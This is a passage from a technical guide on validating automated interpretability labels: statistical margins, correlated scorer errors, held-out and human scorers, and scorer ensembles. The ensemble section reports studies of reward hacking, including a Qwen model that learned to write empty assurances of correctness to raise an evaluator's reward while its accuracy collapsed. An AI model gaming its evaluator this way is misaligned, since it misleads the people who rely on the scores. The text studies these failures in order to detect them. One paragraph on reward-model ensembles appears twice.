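With k labels and n contexts, the error in the Ladder's best score is at most a constant times (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), even if every label depends on all the earlier answers. For ten labels and 1,000 contexts, this expression is 0.21 without the constant, so the guarantee is of little use for a single feature. For 100,000 contexts, it is 0.05. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of contexts needed grows in proportion to the number of competing accounts, so five separate revision runs against the same test set would need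 about five times as many.

A competition organizer has a fixed supply of labelled data, but a researcher can run new documents through the model and record the activations. So for common features, drawing a fresh test set is simpler and safer than reusing an old one. Methods for reusing a test set help most when the feature is rare or the test depends on human judgments.

### Stopping early and testing where errors are likely

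Researchers often check the results while a test is still running and stop once the gain looks convincing. An ordinary 95% interval isn't valid under this practice, because each look is another chance to stop on a lucky result. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. A simple version allows an error of

√(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²),

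after n tests. The terms δₙ add up to δ over all possible n, so the total risk of a wrong interval is at most δ. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 contexts, the margin is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for a single look at a sample size fixed in advance.

A more complex version adapts to how much the scores vary and needs far fewer tests. In one of Asiaee's experiments, it needed 64 tests to confirm that a simplified network matched the original at least 90% of the time, while the simple version needed 1,141. To choose among K candidates, Asiaee divides the permitted error δ by K. The experiments involve interventions on networks rather than text explanations, but the mathematics requires only that each test's score have a fixed range.

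With the same framework, a researcher can sample more of the contexts where a label is likely to fail without distorting the overall error rate. Suppose 1% of ordinary non-activating contexts contain the word "stop", and a label wrongly matches 60% of these and 2% of the others. If half the negatives in the test come from the "stop" group, the raw error rate is 31%. Weighting each group by its true frequency gives 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.6%, the error rate on ordinary non-activating text. This works only if the researcher draws at random from groups whose frequency is known, so it doesn't suit negatives picked for being the most similar to an activating sentence.

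### Errors that fresh contexts repeat

Asiaee cautions that a valid interval doesn't show that the score measures the right thing. The scorer has the same quirks on every new context, so a larger test only measures an inflated score more precisely. This is why the winning label in the worked example for best-of-n sampling still scored 0.55 on fresh contexts, although an independent scorer gave it 0.44.

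## Checking the gain with held-out scorers and people

A second scorer is a useful check only if its errors differ from those of the first. If both overrate explanations that quote trigger words, an explanation optimized for the first scorer will also do well on the second, and the second score will seem to confirm the gain.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes as judges. The judges picked the better of two chatbot answers, and the researchers compared their choices with a trusted answer key. The error correlations they found can be put into the worked example for best-of-n sampling, where the winning label led the average candidate by 0.21 and only 0.04 of that was real. If the two scorers' quirks are equally large and correlate at r, the second scorer should show a lead on fresh contexts of

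0.21 × (0.20 + 0.51r),

where 0.20 and 0.51 are the shares of the variance that came from true quality and from quirks.

| r | Judges with about this error correlation | Lead on the second scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully independent judges | 0.04 |
| 0.07 | A frontier model and a small open model | 0.05 |
| 0.21 | Small open models | 0.06 |
| 0.56 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.10 |
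| 1 | The same judge twice | 0.15 |

Even with three of the best available models, each from a different company, the held-out scorer would more than double the apparent gain. The same error correlation would make the earlier method for estimating the share of true quality unreliable, because the two scorers' grades would correlate at 0.49 instead of 0.20. Nobody seems to have measured error correlations for scorers of feature explanations, so the values of r are only a guide.

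### Other prompts and other models

The smallest change is to keep the model and rewrite the prompt. He et al. did this for SAEExplainer, using different prompts to generate the training texts and the texts for generative accuracy. Changing the prompt prevents the explainer from fitting one prompt, but the model still interprets words the same way. In Hossain's main group of ten judges (five small open models with two prompts each), judges with the same prompt style shared no more errors than judges with different styles.

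Changing the model doesn't reliably help either. On one dataset, judges built on the same model had slightly less correlated errors than judges built on different models, but on another dataset their errors were more correlated. Frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as three Gemini models had with one another.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. When any two of the 71 models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even from different companies. Some questions may have one very tempting wrong answer, but the reason for the agreement hardly matters when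 choosing a held-out scorer.

Even a different type of judge can repeat a scorer's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with two "decision models", one of them Jev, the commercial scorer in Chen's shuffling test. Jev's developer warns that it may read negation too literally. Language models explicitly instructed to pay attention to negation still repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

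The lowest correlation in Hossain's data, 0.07, was between frontier models and small open ones. The small models were right on only about 66% of pairs, compared with 92% for the three frontier models in the table, but they made different mistakes. Accepting lower accuracy to get different mistakes can be worthwhile when checking an average gain over thousands of features, because independent errors average out and shared ones don't. The small model must still be able to use the labels, since a scorer that can't will show no gain even when there is one.

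*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives some idea of how capable a scorer has to be. Models and a person had to find the one text in five that didn't activate a feature, without seeing any label. Across 56 features, the accuracy of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, correlated with the person's at 0.64. The accuracy of four larger models correlated with the person's at 0.77 to 0.84 and with one another's at 0.85 to 0.91.

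Most of that last difference could come from the person's smaller sample. The person was tested on only 10 to 20 sets of texts per feature, while the models were tested on 100. If the features' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.25, a sample of 15 sets would by itself lower a perfect correlation to about 0.92. The difference could also mean that the models share errors that people don't make.

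The held-out scorer should differ from the explainer too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges favour models similar to themselves, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate less accurate models, especially those from their own company. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself. Similarly, an explainer and a scorer from the same family may interpret a vague phrase the same way, so the label works for both models but not for a human reader.

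### Another kind of score

A different kind of score can reveal errors that every scorer of the original kind would miss. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a 2023 audit of OpenAI's explanations, is an early example. The researchers sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences that fit each label and checked whether the neuron activated on them. They also searched a large corpus for texts that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them.

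Besides the precision of 0.64 mentioned earlier, the labels had a recall of 0.50 and a mean F1 of 0.56. Nobody had optimized them, but picking the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons is itself a form of selection. Within this group, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so a higher score was no sign of a better label. (All the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation, so the result says little about neurons with lower scores.)

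In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on labels that really were optimized. They introduced the input and output scores that He and colleagues later used, and applied them to Transluce's labels for 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For comparison, they wrote one set of ordinary labels from Transluce's activation data and another based only on the tokens each neuron promotes in the model's output.

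| Labels | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Transluce, selected by simulation score | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Based on promoted tokens | 71.2% | 45.8% |

This check was fairly distant from the original selection process, because Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the test texts and judged the outputs, whereas Transluce had selected the labels with a fine-tuned Llama simulator. The gain of 4.2 points in the input score is well beyond chance and removes 29% of the failures. At least part of Transluce's improvement was therefore real, though some of it may come from fine-tuning the explainer rather than from selection. Incomplete or overly broad labels can also pass the input-score test.

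### Effects on the model's output

The output score is a more distant check because it doesn't depend on which texts activate the feature. Transluce's labels gained only 2.1 points on it, which could be due to chance. Both Transluce's labels and the ordinary ones scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, while the labels based on promoted tokens scored clearly above it.

A small gain on an output score doesn't prove that a label is false, because what triggers a feature can differ from what the feature does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two descriptions of each of 100 SAE features, one based on activating texts and one on promoted tokens. Both descriptions had passed both the input and output tests, yet only 41% of the pairs were similar, and 13% had no clear relation. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and how well explanations described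 a feature's effect on the output. An output score is therefore a fair test of labels used to steer the model, but a poor one if the labels only claim to describe inputs.

The 2023 audit also tested whether neurons chosen by their labels and scores affected the model's answers. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the chosen neurons' activations with their values from the same prompt about the year 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, they changed the answer about as often as random neurons. Neurons chosen directly for their activations on the relevant words did so far more often, so suitable neurons existed, but the labels were a poor guide to them.

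The strictest test, which Bills and colleagues considered their gold standard, replaces real activations with simulated ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried it on one layer of the small model Pythia-160M. They approximated the layer with 32,768 sparse features and had Llama 3 8B predict each activation from the feature's label. Pythia-160M's predictions were then about as bad as when they set the layer's output to zero.

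False positives were the main cause. The labels correctly ruled out activation in about 80% of the cases where a feature was inactive. Even 99% would not have been enough, because the labels would still have wrongly switched on more than 300 features at a token where only 32 should be active. With present labels, this test is probably too hard to show a moderate improvement. But Paulo and Belrose also found that labels with higher detection scores had fewer errors of both kinds. This is some evidence that detection scores track label quality when nobody has optimized the labels against them.

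### People who don't know the source

People are the most expensive scorers, but they are the labels' intended readers. Raters should not know which labels were optimized, or their expectations may affect the result.

SAEExplainer's human test seems to be the only published blind comparison of reward-trained feature labels with other labels. Its three annotators could not see the method names, the feature numbers or the correct answers. They saw the features, the questions and the two texts within each question in random order.

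Correcting for guessing makes the differences between the labels clearer. An annotator who can't use a label still picks the right text half the time, so an accuracy of 87% means that SAEExplainer's labels helped with about 75% of the features. The corresponding figures are 63% for Claude's labels, 49% for GPT's and 24% for the default labels. The human results therefore confirm the ranking of the four sources by generative accuracy, the automatic measure.

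Even when the methods' names are hidden, annotators could learn to recognize a method by its style. For example, all the published SAEExplainer labels for Gemma 2 27B begin with "The neuron fires on". This does little harm in a test like He's, where annotators predict which text activates the feature, but it matters more if they rate how good a label sounds. In that case, a model could first rewrite all the labels in one format, provided somebody checks that the meaning stays the same.

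The choice of texts matters as much as the blinding. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, perhaps the most common human test shows raters only inputs that strongly activate the feature and asks whether the label fits them. On such a test, the label "text" would get a perfect score. The ratings that Paulo and colleagues collected have a related weakness, because raters could call an explanation unrelated, vaguely related, incomplete or correct, but not too broad. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings (0.69) and embedding scores had the lowest (0.32). A high correlation with such ratings is weak evidence that a scorer penalizes broad labels.

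*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how well an explanation fits a neuron's activations across all inputs. It uses a Bayesian method to combine several people's noisy ratings, which reduces the number of ratings needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about five. The study used vision models, so the reduction may differ for text.

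A human test can also be too small. SAEExplainer's labels led Claude's by six percentage points. A study would need about 430 features to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size, assuming the two labels produce different answers for a fifth of the features. With one answer per label and half a minute per answer, that would take about seven hours, which is practical for a final check but not for every round of optimization.

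More than one person should take part. In a smaller version of the test without labels, Claude's accuracy across 40 features correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with another's, but each person saw only three to five sets of texts per feature.

### Testing the wording

A held-out scorer can show that a label benefits from a quirk, but not which words are responsible. To find them, a researcher can change the label in small steps:

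1. Have a model that played no part in the optimization write five paraphrases, and discard any that change the meaning.
2. Shorten the label as far as possible while keeping every condition.
3. Make further versions that each lack one clause.
4. Score all versions on the same fresh contexts, with both the original scorer and a held-out one.

The table uses invented scores to show what the results might look like for the label "the word 'stop' in refusals, after 'don't' or 'won't', often in tense dialogue".

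| Version | Original scorer | Held-out scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Full label | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Average of five paraphrases | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Shortened: "'stop' in refusals after 'don't'/'won't', often tense dialogue" | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Without "in refusals" | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Without "after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Without "often in tense dialogue" | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The paraphrases keep the meaning but lose 0.08 on the original scorer, which points to a quirk of that scorer. Deleting "often in tense dialogue" lowers the original score by almost as much but barely changes the held-out score, so that phrase is the likely source. The clause about "don't" and "won't" contains real information, because both scores fall without it. "In refusals" adds nothing and can go. The final label is "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", which should score lower than the full label but be at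 least as accurate.

Paraphrasing can also lower a score because the paraphrases are clumsy, so the researcher should paraphrase the unoptimized label as well. If its score also drops by 0.08, the optimized wording has no special advantage. Inconsistent grading is another possible cause, especially with fuzzing scores, which varied a lot between paraphrases in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. If a paraphrase changes the scorer's verdict on 20 contexts, and 15 of those verdicts were right before and wrong afterwards, inconsistent grading is an unlikely explanation, because chance would produce such a lopsided result only about 2% of the time.

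A scorer's quirk can also depend on a phrase's meaning rather than its exact words. If the scorer overrates every mention of tense dialogue, the paraphrases will score as high as the original, much as private codes in natural language autoencoders can survive paraphrase. In that case, only the deletion test would reveal the quirk.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description gives a text generator more chances to include an activating word, while a concise one is easier for a judge to match with the model's output. Shortening a description may therefore lower its generation score even if no useful information is lost.

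Some labels need rewording before the test makes sense. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* discusses the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which could mean all such punctuation or only periods. Deleting the second half leaves only the broad reading, so the researcher should also score "periods" alone. More than 30% of OpenAI's neuron explanations contain the phrase "related to", which is also unclear.

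### Several scorers in the objective

A researcher with several scorers may want to optimize against their average. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what this achieves. In a simple version of their model, the error of scorer j is c + uⱼ, where c is common to all scorers and uⱼ is specific to one. With J scorers, the variance of the average error is

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

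Averaging more scorers reduces only the error variance they don't share. If their errors correlate at 0.56, as those of the three frontier judges do, at least 56% of a single scorer's error variance remains however many are averaged. Two fully independent scorers would leave only 50%. In the worked example, the real gain from choosing the best of 20 candidates is 0.042 with one scorer, 0.045 with three scorers correlated at 0.56, and 0.052 with three independent scorers.

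Disagreement between the scorers can't reveal an error they all share. If they all overrate labels with quoted trigger words by 0.05, their scores are the same as if those labels really were 0.05 better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the two cases can't be distinguished without outside evidence or further assumptions. Outside evidence contains errors too, and these look the same as errors shared by all the scorers. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend two sources of outside evidence that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a held-out judge.

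Training experiments are consistent with the theory. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that averaging several reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the models shared some errors. Combining reward models worked better when they differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

"Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking" (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that averaging several reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the models shared some errors. Reward models that differed from the start of pretraining worked better together than ones that differed only in fine-tuning.

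In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems. The reward was the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Averaging four evaluators from different model families smoothed the reward but did not prevent the collapse.

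Giving the evaluator the true answer for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and even 1% prevented most of the damage. For feature explanations, the equivalent might be to include some features whose function the researcher already knows. Nobody seems to have tried this, and a feature's correct label is harder to establish than the answer to an arithmetic problem.

A scorer no longer provides an independent check once it is part of the objective or is used to decide when training stops or which of several runs to keep. At least one scorer therefore has to be kept out of all these uses. It makes sense to optimize against scorers that take little compute, hold out the scorer that differs most from them within the budget, and finish with a human test.

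### Reading four figures together

The final diagnosis compares the new labels with the old ones on four measures: the optimized score, the same scorer on fresh contexts, a held-out scorer and a blind human test. These measures use different scales, so the researcher should compare each gain with its own margin of error. In the table below, "up" means a gain clearly larger than that margin. "Flat" means the test was large enough to detect a worthwhile gain and found none. A small test with an uncertain result counts as neither.

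Real results are often mixtures of these cases. In the worked example, both chance and quirks contributed to the lead, and quirks are the bigger problem to fix. SAEExplainer's labels fit the first row when compared with the default labels, if new texts for unseen features count as fresh contexts. The human comparison with Claude's labels is too uncertain to place them in a row. Transluce's labels have no human comparison with unselected ones, so the first and fourth rows both remain possible.

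| Optimized score | Same scorer, fresh contexts | Held-out scorer | Human test | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | Up | Real improvement | Adopt the new labels |
| Up | Flat | Flat | Flat | Chance in the contexts | Use more contexts or fewer candidates |
| Up | Up | Flat | Flat | Quirk of the original scorer | Test the wording, then add a different scorer to the objective and keep another outside |
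| Up | Up | Up | Flat | Quirk common to both scorers, or mismatch | Add close negatives or change the kind of score |
| Up | Up | Up | Down | Wording that helps models but confuses people | Rewrite in plain words and rescore |
| Up | Up | Flat | Up | Held-out scorer too weak, or measuring something else | Try it on features with known functions |
| Up | Flat | Up | Up | Fresh contexts unlike the earlier ones | Draw a new set with the original sampling method |
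| Flat | Flat | Flat | Up | Score insensitive to something that helps readers | Change the score before optimizing further |
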